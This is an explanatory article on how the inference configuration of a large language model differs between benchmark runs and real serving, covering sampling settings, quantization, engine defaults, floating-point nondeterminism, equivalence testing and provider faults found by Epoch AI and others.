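# Differences between the AI model configuration that is tested and the one users are served

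## What is tested and what is served

Companies and outside researchers test large language models with exam questions, programming tasks and requests that a safe model should refuse, and they publish the scores. Each score comes from one particular combination of machines, software and settings. People use the model through a chat app, a coding tool or a company's help page, where it runs on other machines and often with other settings. The model's name is the same in both cases, so people who read the scores have little reason to suspect a difference.

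Inference means running a model after training, and the inference configuration is everything besides the trained model that shapes an answer. Testers run the model in a reference configuration. Real users get their answers from a served configuration, and a popular model usually has several of these at once. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, compared 19 endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) that all offered gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published.

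### From weights to an answer

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called weights. Developers save many versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints. To generate text, a program splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights. This gives every token in the vocabulary a number, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

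Sampling is the picking step, and its best-known setting is the temperature, T. A token with logit z_i gets the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. At T = 0 the program, by convention, always takes the top token, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, cuts off the tail: the program keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the third token in the example can never appear.

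A model's answer depends on its weights W, the inference configuration C and the user's request x, so the possible answers y follow a distribution P(y | x, W, C). A benchmark estimates how good those answers are on average at one value of C. Small changes in C can have large effects on the answer because each token becomes input for the next. One changed token early on can lead to a completely different text (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026, *The Silent Hyperparameter*).

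### One request, step by step

GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Suppose a student types one of them into a study app that runs on gpt-oss-120b. The serving path is the route the request takes from the app to the answer.

The app's builder may have bought access through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, and it may not be the model's developer. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* documentation, the router by default picks a provider at random, with weights that depend on price, speed, error rates and whether the provider's tool calls are well formed. The documentation does not list numerical precision or benchmark accuracy as factors. Two identical questions can therefore go to two different served configurations, although follow-up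 messages in a conversation go to the same provider while it still has the conversation cached. Customers can choose which providers to use, forbid fallbacks to others, or filter by precision, though one of the precision labels is "unknown".

Each provider sets a context window, which is the most text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once, and an output limit, which is the most it may write. Both matter more for reasoning models, which write out long working before the answer and can use up the limit on it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one small model on school maths problems and got 0.08 per cent right with room for eight tokens, against 93.18 per cent with room for 1,024. No provider would set a limit of eight, but Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, found that several offered less than the 32,000-plus tokens gpt-oss-120b needs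 to handle GPQA Diamond properly. Some also cut answers off below the limit they advertised.

Before the model sees the question, software assembles the prompt. The app usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions the student doesn't see, such as "explain your steps to a first-year student". A chat template then joins the instructions, earlier messages and question into one string, with special markers between them. The software must also correctly pass on the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much working the model writes before it answers. Epoch AI found that one provider did not receive the correct effort setting from OpenRouter, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance.

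The assembled prompt goes to an inference engine, the software that runs the trained model. Common engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The engine loads the weights at a given precision, or number of bits per weight. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for exact digits. FP8 uses eight bits, and INT4 uses four, which can represent only 16 distinct values. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory. For example, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits and 50 gigabytes at four. A later section explains how quantization can affect a model's refusals.

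The engine also processes many users' requests together in batches and reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. Because computers round numbers, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the chip, the engine and how the operator has spread the model over several chips. Epoch AI reports that the way the model is spread has a small but measurable effect.

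Sampling uses any settings the app sent and defaults for the rest. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, penalizes repeated tokens unless the user turns the penalty off, which disrupts step-by-step mathematics, where numbers need to be repeated.

Safeguards are protections added outside the model's weights. They are typically classifiers, separate models that score a prompt or an answer for danger and can block it. A developer can also train a model to refuse requests, and the effect of that training is part of the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the trained refusals but not the company's classifiers.

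### The same question in a benchmark run

Evaluators put GPQA questions to a model using a fixed template, but the template and settings vary between evaluation programs. Epoch AI compared four public programs and found that each worded its template differently, only some used a system message, and the default temperatures were 0, 0.5 and 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied by at least as much, so these settings had no clear effect in this case.

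The evaluator then either sends requests to a provider or runs the model on rented machines. Pape and colleagues rented machines and fixed nearly every setting: one Nvidia H100 chip, FP16 weights, temperature 0, one request at a time, and output limits of 2,048 tokens for standard models and 32,768 for reasoning models. Other researchers can repeat this set-up exactly, but almost no provider serves users this way. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the simultaneous requests and changing batches of production.

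According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the providers that serve them, creates its reference by running the official weights itself at the highest precision recommended for the model. For gpt-oss-120b, it uses eight Nvidia B200 chips, the SGLang engine and a four-bit format for much of the model, because OpenAI released it in that format. So "full precision" does not always mean 16 bits, and a provider that advertises four-bit weights may be running the model exactly as its developer intended.

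Evaluators also tend to test models at or near their highest settings. The same index uses the highest reasoning mode and the longest output each endpoint supports. Epoch AI's table of model scores has entries such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "Claude Opus 4.6 (max)", but a user who keeps the default effort setting may get a lower one. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times in its general benchmarks, whereas a user would probably give up much sooner.

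Unlike ordinary use, a benchmark also needs a program to extract the final answer from the text and mark it. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same set of outputs and got accuracies between 54.59 and 90.37 per cent, although a human reader would have seen the same answers each time.

| Step or setting | Typical benchmark run | Request from an app's user |
|---|---|---|
| Route | One chosen endpoint, or the evaluator's own machines | Direct to a provider, or whichever one the router picks |
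| System prompt | None, or one short line | The app's instructions, sometimes long |
| Other input | The bare question | Earlier messages, documents, tool results |
| Context and output limits | Large enough for the task, if the evaluator checked | The provider's limit, or a lower one set by the app |
| Reasoning effort | Often the highest | The default, or the app's choice |
| Sampling | Fixed and recorded, often temperature 0 to 1 | The app's values, with provider defaults for the rest |
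| Precision | The developer's recommended format, or FP16 | The provider's choice, not always disclosed |
| Engine and hardware | One version on one machine type | Several, and they change over time |
| Load | Often light; one request at a time in the strictest tests | Many users in the same batch |
| Errors | Repeated retries | The user sees the failure |
| Safeguards | Often none on self-run models; the provider's own otherwise | Those of the provider and the app |

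Some evaluations document the tested configuration well. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of programming agents, lists reasoning effort, type of interface, token limits and, for the models it hosted itself, the hardware. But such records are far from universal. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 conference papers and found 9,018 that used locally run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that released no code, 36 per cent named the inference engine.

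### Three different gaps

People say "the tested model isn't the served model" and mean quite different things by it.

Sometimes the tested and served models have different weights, either because the developer tested one checkpoint and released another or because the tested version has extra parts that customers never get. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, describes a vendor whose published claims rest on a private adapter, a small add-on set of weights trained for one task. Outside developers can ship only the general base model, so nobody outside the vendor can check the claims. The audit does not present this as misconduct, and the private version may perform as reported. Operators can also change the weights without announcing it, by splitting traffic between two versions behind one address, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain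 of AI Systems* (2026) describes.

In other cases the weights are the same but somebody runs them differently, with another engine, a lower precision, a shorter output limit or other sampling defaults. When Pape and colleagues changed only the engine, one model's score on school maths problems moved by up to 16.6 percentage points. Quantization is a borderline case because a quantized file contains different numbers. It seems more useful to count it as part of the configuration, since it involves no new training goal and whoever runs the model usually makes the decision, though Verma counts it as a checkpoint in its own right. Changing the engine can also change the weights. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), a comparison of engines, notes that Ollama loads its own converted FP16 file, so a difference between Ollama and another engine combines the effects of software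 and weights.

The remaining gap arises when two products use the same running model. The engine, precision and limits may be identical, but one product adds a system prompt, a search tool and a classifier, while the other adds nothing. A scaffold, or harness, is the program that supplies a model's prompts and tools and manages its context. Strictly, all of this is also part of the inference configuration, but it deserves separate treatment because a provider can reproduce the reference deployment perfectly without narrowing this gap.

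*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a medical case that gives an idea of how large the gap can be. In a 2024 randomized trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the control group on diagnostic reasoning, but doctors with access to it scored only two points above colleagues without it, not a significant difference. In a follow-up, doctors and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. These were separate trials, so the comparison between them is loose, but the first trial by itself shows that a model's score alone can be a poor guide to its performance in use. The effect of a scaffold can also differ between models, so an evaluator cannot measure it once and apply it everywhere. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level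 Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a scaffold that lifted one model to the top of a scale and left another where it was.

### Who sets what

With a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, most of the choices sit with one company. With an open-weight model they scatter.

| Setting | Closed model | Open-weight model with many providers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer publishes them; each provider picks the version it loads |
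| Precision, engine, hardware | Developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Each provider |
| Context and output limits | Developer sets the ceiling; the app can go lower | Each provider sets a ceiling, sometimes below what the model allows |
| Sampling, reasoning effort | App, within the options the developer offers | App, within the options the provider supports |
| System prompt, tools | App; the developer may add its own | App; the provider may alter the prompt |
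| Safeguards | Developer, plus any the app adds | Provider and app, if they add any |

Having few providers makes a closed model easier to manage but harder to inspect. The operators of *compar:IA* (2026), a French government site where people compare models in French, write that they cannot verify whether a proprietary system's response comes from the language model alone or also from routing, tools, or processing before or after the model runs. Anyone can build a reference deployment of an open-weight model, but a provider's own set-up stays mostly hidden. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) list changes that may occur while a model's name stays the same: quantization, further training, safety layers, rewritten prompts, new decoding defaults, and a switch to a related variant. They propose treating a hosted model as a service tied to one provider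 at one time. Several of them work for a company that operates a router, and they declare this conflict of interest.

Providers depart from the reference for ordinary reasons. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its endpoint index, it observed that they give up some accuracy for speed and lower cost, "and sometimes they simply ship bugs".

Pape and colleagues sort the 200 engines and services they surveyed by how much the user controls: 121 are engines that people run themselves, 51 are managed platforms and 28 are routers. They recommend that users report different details for each group. Anyone who runs an engine should report its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware and the prompt template. A customer of a managed platform can report only the provider, the model identifier, the date, the settings sent and any version marker the service returns. A router's customer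 should also report which provider answered each request and whether retries or fallbacks were on. When nobody outside the service can hold the route or the model version constant, they advise describing the result as time-dependent.

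## When two configurations count as the same model

Companies often offer a faster or cheaper configuration of a model and describe it as the same model with no loss of quality. Whether that is true depends on what "the same" means. Take two configurations, C_1 and C_2, that run the same weights W. Someone who calls them the same could mean any of these:

- Identical tokens: at temperature 0, both configurations produce the same text for every request, token for token.
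- Identical output distribution: P(y | x, W, C_1) = P(y | x, W, C_2) for every request x and every answer y. Two particular answers may differ, because sampling is random, but no answer is more likely under one configuration than under the other.
- Equal average score: on a chosen test, the two average scores differ by less than m. The number m is the equivalence margin, the largest difference that people have agreed in advance to treat as harmless.

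*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of speeding up a model along similar lines. A more efficient engine does the same calculation, so in theory it produces identical tokens. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them, changes the calculation but provably keeps the output distribution. Quantization changes the distribution, so the strongest possible claim is that the average score stays the same. On real hardware, rounding errors make these distinctions less clear.

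### Identical tokens

Anyone can check whether two configurations produce identical tokens by running the same prompts through both and comparing the text, but an operator who has changed nothing can still fail this check.

The reason is rounding, which makes the total of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so a sum has to pass 1.0039 to round up. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result here. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking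 Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order varies because a graphics chip (GPU) has many cores, and a kernel, the small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication, splits long sums among them. The split depends on the size of the job, which depends on how many users' requests share the batch. Spreading the model over four chips instead of two can also regroup the sums, and so can reusing earlier calculations. For example, if an engine works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 tokens stored when 48 new ones arrive, it needs five blocks to handle the two groups separately but only four to handle all 128 tokens together.

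Yuan and colleagues write that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, which determines the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its engineers point out that a GPU gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication, and that generating text normally involves no operation whose order depends on which core finishes first. They attribute the unpredictability to server load, which sets the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. This seems the better explanation for ordinary serving, but it doesn't affect the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who deliberately changed the batch size and hardware.

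Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

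Rounding can change the text only where the leading candidates for the next token are close. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Once a token changes, the model continues from different text. Longer answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens that could flip. If, for illustration, rounding flipped one token in 1,000, a 200-token answer would have an 82 per cent chance of coming out unchanged, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would have a chance of about one in 22,000. Reasoning models may be affected more than this comparison suggests, because Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two candidates are often almost tied.

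Their experiment used four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of competition maths and programming problems. They ran every model in 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The engine (vLLM) and the prompts stayed the same, and the temperature was 0. They repeated this at three precisions. The table gives results on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, for a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 and for a non-reasoning model. "Spread" means the standard deviation across the 12 configurations.

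| MATH500, temperature 0 | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B: questions with diverging texts | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Spread of its accuracy, in points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Average spread of its answer length, in tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: questions with diverging texts | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% |
| Spread of its accuracy, in points | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
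| Average spread of its answer length, in tokens | 124 | 41 | 3 |

A question counts as diverging if any of the 12 texts differs from the others, so the 99.6 per cent in the first row is not the rate at which two given configurations differ. (The paper's main text gives 2.2 per cent where its appendix table gives 5.8.) At BF16, the reasoning model's text differed on nearly every question, but its accuracy varied by about one percentage point, or five questions.

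The headline figure is much larger. On AIME 2024, another maths competition, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a spread of 9.15 points at BF16, 5.74 at FP16 and zero at FP32. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. With a spread of 9.15, at least two of the twelve scores must differ by six or more problems, or at least 20 points, which is a lot for a change of hardware and batch size. But the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, about the same. The result looks like rounding changing some answers on a very short test, and gives little reason to think that a particular GPU makes the model worse. Yuan and colleagues saw no clear trend in accuracy when they varied one hardware factor at a time. They didn't run large-scale experiments on models above 70 billion weights or on a wide range of chips.

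Operators can get much closer to identical tokens by using more memory or computing time. Running everything in FP32 doubles memory use and inference time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and under 3.4 per cent of texts diverged. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), LayerCast is still slow and makes matching outputs likely without guaranteeing them. The same paper presents kernels that fix the order of additions across GPU types. In a speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 42 on the lab's repeatable version, which its engineers had not optimized much.

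Identical tokens would be a poor definition of sameness even if they were easy to achieve. The definition is too strict, since a server under light load could count as a different model from the same server under heavy load. It is also too lax. Suppose one configuration gives three tokens the logits 2, 1 and 0 and another gives them 2, 1.9 and 1.8. At temperature 0 both always pick the top token, so their texts match. At temperature 1 the top token has a 67 per cent chance in the first configuration and 37 per cent in the second, so users who sample would get quite different answers.

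### Identical output distribution

Comparing output distributions catches that case and matches what users experience, because it covers rare answers as well as typical ones. By this standard, a configuration still counts as the same model after a change of random seed and, in theory, with speculative decoding. Lowering the temperature, quantizing the model, or adding a system prompt makes it a different one.

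A busy server is harder to classify because each batch size gives slightly different logits. Strictly, its output distribution changes with the load. Treating the load as another source of randomness and averaging over it gives each server a single distribution, but servers with different traffic still have slightly different distributions.

The effect of load on accuracy seems small. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at temperature 0.7 and compared average accuracy across six combinations of batch size and GPU count. On AIME at BF16, the reasoning model in the table had a spread of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64 runs. The spread also fell for the other three models. If rounding had made the model better or worse in some configurations, extra runs would have made the difference clearer instead of shrinking it. So rounding mostly seems to change individual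 answers at random without changing average accuracy. These results cover accuracy on 30 problems, so they can't rule out a shift in something the model does once in 10,000 answers.

Nobody can check the whole distribution, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of individual tokens, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) does, or collect many answers and compare summaries of them. Pape and colleagues compared the top token's log-probability up to the point where two texts diverge, and found that most engines were within 0.01 of the reference, a relative change of about 1 per cent in the token's probability. Customers checking whether a provider has swapped the model have to rely on such partial evidence, as a later section explains.

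### Equal average score

Companies usually report average scores, and the busy server easily passes on that measure with any sensible margin. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change.

The difference between two configurations' scores can understate how often their answers differ. Pape and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B the 1,319 school maths problems of GSM8K. The model got 78.47 per cent right with their reference engine, Hugging Face's transformers library, and 61.87 per cent right with Ollama. The disagreement rate, the share of questions on which the two configurations gave different answers, right or wrong, was 27.37 per cent, or 361 questions.

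It is possible to work out roughly where those 361 came from. Let b be the number of questions that were right on the reference and wrong on Ollama, c the number that went the other way, and e the number that were wrong on both with different answers. The reference got 1,035 questions right and Ollama 816, so

b + c + e = 361

b − c = 1,035 − 816 = 219

Since e can't be negative, b + c is at most 361. Adding the two lines gives 2b ≤ 580, so b is at most 290 (21.99 per cent of all questions) and c is at most 71 (5.38 per cent). Since c can't be negative either, b is at least 219. So between 219 and 290 questions went from right to wrong, and at most 71 went from wrong to right.

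Here the difference in scores revealed that the two configurations behaved differently. If the scores had been equal, the same disagreement rate could have included 180 questions that went from right to wrong and another 180 that went from wrong to right, without any change in the average.

This does happen with real models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two accuracies were exactly equal, and in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions, on which 34 went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh also ran two four-bit versions of one Qwen model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but 9.12 per cent of the marks changed in one direction and 8.54 per cent in the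 other. (These figures count only changed marks. A disagreement rate also includes questions where both answers are wrong but different, so it can only be the same or higher.)

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Kübler and colleagues point out that a model's answers can change between correct and incorrect even when nobody has optimized the model. With sampling, a model that solves a problem with probability p will get different marks on two tries with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32 per cent when p is 0.8. A disagreement rate therefore means little until someone measures how often the reference configuration disagrees with itself and subtracts that noise. In the Ollama case the noise was close to zero, because each engine got the same score with all 12 random seeds. Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap between the engines to Ollama's defaults, including the repetition penalty.

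Whether the remaining flips matter depends on the user. Someone who asks a model many unrelated questions is no worse off if it fails on different ones at the same rate. A company that tried 50 of its own prompts before launch cares whether those 50 still work, and an equal average score on a public test doesn't guarantee that.

### Showing that two scores are equal

Suppose a provider quantizes a model, runs 200 questions on both versions, and finds that 12 questions went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, a drop of two percentage points. The usual check is McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues adapt for language models. It leaves out the 180 questions whose marks stayed the same and compares the 20 that changed with 20 tosses of a fair coin. Twelve or more heads come up about 25 per cent of the time, so the provider reports no significant difference.

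But almost any small test would have given the provider the same non-significant result. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, there would be 120 flips one way and 80 the other. The chance of a drop at least this large between two equally accurate versions then falls to about 0.3 per cent, so the drop is significant, even though the two versions are exactly as far apart as before. A non-significant result often means only that the test was too short to detect a difference.

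An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two scores differ by at least the margin m, and the data must reject it. The standard procedure is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test has to rule out that the new configuration is worse by m or more, and the other that it is better by m or more. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

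In the example with 200 questions, the interval runs from about −5.7 to +1.7 points, so with a margin of two points the provider has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 2,000 questions, it runs from −3.2 to −0.8. This interval excludes zero, so the drop is detectable. The versions still fail the equivalence test at a margin of two points, but they pass at five. A configuration can therefore be measurably worse and still count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *NOLLI* (2026) reports real cases of this in a comparison of models on the same kinds of puzzle in English and Korean. Four models differed detectably between the languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all were equivalent within its margin of 10 points.

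A ten-point margin would be generous to a provider. Choosing a margin means judging how large a difference would matter in practice, and people have to do this before they see the results, or they can pick a margin that fits them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its five-point margin by noting that the groups of models in the study were 30 to 48 points apart, so a five-point difference within a group would hardly affect anyone's choice. It also reports results for margins of three and seven points, so readers who disagree can draw their own conclusions.

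Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from research papers, model descriptions and software vendors. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a measured result. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and several are probably correct. But when he applied a two-point margin to the 309 comparisons in his collection from a recent vendor's models, 17.2 per cent passed as equivalent, 6.1 per cent showed a detectable difference, and 77.7 per cent showed neither. The number of questions needed to settle such cases depends on the margin and on how often the marks flip. A later section works through the calculation.

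A margin also applies to one test only. Two percentage points may be a fair margin on school maths, but if a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, a refusal rate two points lower means 2,000 more answers a day that the developer meant the model to withhold. Equal maths scores don't show whether the refusal rate has changed.

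## How far capability scores move between serving paths

Two scores for the same model can differ because of any part of the serving path or because of the test itself. Pape and colleagues changed only the engine, so they could trace the causes. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis sent the same questions to commercial providers, whose settings differ in many ways. They found wider gaps than Pape and colleagues did, and these gaps are closer to what customers get but harder to explain.

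### Changing only the engine

Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on the engines vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. They compared each engine with their reference, the transformers library. They tested the models on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table gives the gap, in points, between the highest and lowest scores among the six implementations.

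| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The headline figure of 16.6 points is the largest of these 20 gaps. The median is 3.3 points. Only three gaps exceed six points, and Ollama had the lowest score in all three.

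Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. One GPQA question is worth about half a point, so the 4.08-point gap for Qwen3 4B amounts to about eight questions. Running 12 random seeds doesn't rule this out, because at temperature 0 most engines got exactly the same score with each seed. This shows that the engines are consistent, but not that a gap of eight questions would reappear on 198 new ones. Where scores did vary between seeds, they could vary a lot. vLLM's GPQA score for Qwen3 Thinking had a standard deviation of 2.56 points, compared with a gap of 3.45 points between engines.

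To find the causes, Pape and colleagues switched off one engine feature at a time and reran GSM8K and GPQA. The largest effects came from default settings that the user may not know about.

Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the logit of any token that has already appeared. In the usual formulation, the engine divides a positive logit by the penalty. For example, a model halfway through a sum may need to write 48 again. If 48 has a logit of 20 and 47, which hasn't appeared yet, has 19, the penalty lowers the logit of 48 to 18.2, so the model writes 47 and continues from the wrong number. Turning the penalty off by setting it to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points, from 61.87 to 73.54 per cent. Llama gained 1.67 points and Qwen3 4B gained nothing.

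The other was an extra beginning-of-text marker. Pape and colleagues had applied each model's chat template themselves and told Ollama not to change the prompt, but Ollama still added its own marker at the front. LMDeploy did the same with the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra marker raised Llama's GSM8K score on Ollama by 8.34 points, and the DeepSeek model's by 7.35 on Ollama and 4.70 on LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use such a marker.

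These two defaults seem to explain nearly all of the large GSM8K gaps. Pape and colleagues report the effect of each fix separately. Adding both gains to Llama's 74.30 per cent on Ollama gives 84.31, close to the reference score of 84.23. For the DeepSeek model, the same sum gives 80.89, which is above the reference score of 78.47, so the effects of the two fixes probably overlap. Once LMDeploy's extra marker was removed, the five implementations other than Ollama all scored between 78.24 and 78.47 per cent with the DeepSeek model, a difference of three questions out of 1,319.

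On GPQA the defaults matter less, and more disagreement is left over. Without Ollama, the DeepSeek model's scores still ranged from 31.31 to 35.86 per cent, or nine questions. The researchers looked for the source in the optimizations that make engines fast:

- Turning off the reuse of earlier calculations raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score on Ollama by 3.54 points and lowered it on llama.cpp by 0.51.
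- CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that an engine can replay. Turning them off made no difference to the score in several cases, and moved it by up to 1.52 points in others.
- In FP16, two candidate tokens sometimes have exactly the same logit. The PyTorch library, which transformers uses, then takes the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy takes whichever one its parallel search happens to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points.

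The more predictable tie-break probably didn't make the model worse at science. A change of 3.54 points is seven questions, and if the new tie-break had switched 50 answers between right and wrong at random, the net change would typically be about that size. Pape and colleagues found no optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores, and no single layer of the network where the numbers went wrong. Small differences built up from layer to layer until a different token scored highest.

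In the study, wrong defaults greatly reduced some models' accuracy, but anyone who knows about them can correct them. Numerical drift is much harder to remove, but it mostly changes which questions a model gets right rather than how many. It can still change which of two closely matched models scores higher. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 35.86 to 33.33 per cent with transformers and lost by 35.35 to 35.86 with LMDeploy. That was the only such reversal in 20 combinations of engine and test. A developer could also exploit drift by trying several engines and publishing the best score, since no engine was best for every model. Ollama, for example, had the worst average rank overall but the best for Qwen3 30B. Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before the evaluation, and say they have no evidence that anyone has picked one to inflate a result.

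The gaps persisted through several changes to the set-up. On another type of Nvidia chip, the L40, the largest gap was 17.21 points, and at temperature 0.7 it was nearly the same as at temperature 0. But the study covers only one version of each engine, no model above 30 billion weights and no commercial endpoint. It also tested safety behaviour in less depth, though one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals) differed by 8.9 points between engines.

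Providers can't avoid these differences by serving the reference implementation, because it is too slow. Qwen3 Thinking 30B produced about 13 tokens a second with transformers and 152 with SGLang. An answer at the 32,768-token limit would take about 43 minutes with transformers and under four with SGLang.

Readers of research papers usually can't tell whether an engine affected a result. Of the 9,018 papers in the survey by Pape and colleagues, three quarters linked to code or a project page, and 6,098 of those links led to GitHub repositories. But 460 of the repositories had been deleted, were empty or contained only documentation, and another 1,778 had code without any list of the software it needed. The researchers sorted the repositories with a language model and checked a random sample by hand.

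### Buying the same model from different providers

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on five open-weight models through a range of providers and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs for each combination of model and provider, while evaluators usually average eight to 32. It retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. Scores differed between providers for every model, by varying amounts.

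The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes one of Epoch AI's charts, which shows GLM-4.6's scores on 15 endpoints. The model scored around 80 per cent on Together and on Fireworks' own API, and below 40 per cent on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Rounding can't explain a gap of that size. If 80 per cent of a provider's complete answers were right and everything else counted as wrong, a score of 40 per cent would mean that half the answers were missing or incomplete.

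That is roughly what Epoch AI found when it looked at the failures.

| Fault | Where it occurred | What a customer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The provider rejected requests because there were too many | Mainly GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter: Fireworks, GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow | An error or a delay, perhaps nothing under light use |
| Empty or cut-off answers, although the output limit wasn't reached | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter | A blank or unfinished answer |
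| Output limit lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras | Long answers that stop midway |
| Output limit as advertised but too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras with gpt-oss-120b | The same, on hard questions |
| Reasoning effort not passed on | Amazon Bedrock with gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter | No benefit from choosing high effort |
| No answer within ten minutes | A few requests | Depends on the app's own time limit |
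| The model repeated itself until it hit the limit | Rare | A long, useless answer |

Fireworks' own API was among the best for GLM-4.6, but requests sent to Fireworks through OpenRouter ran into rejections and cut-off answers. The problem seems to lie somewhere between the router and the provider. A customer who chose Fireworks for its good score could still have got worse service by going through OpenRouter.

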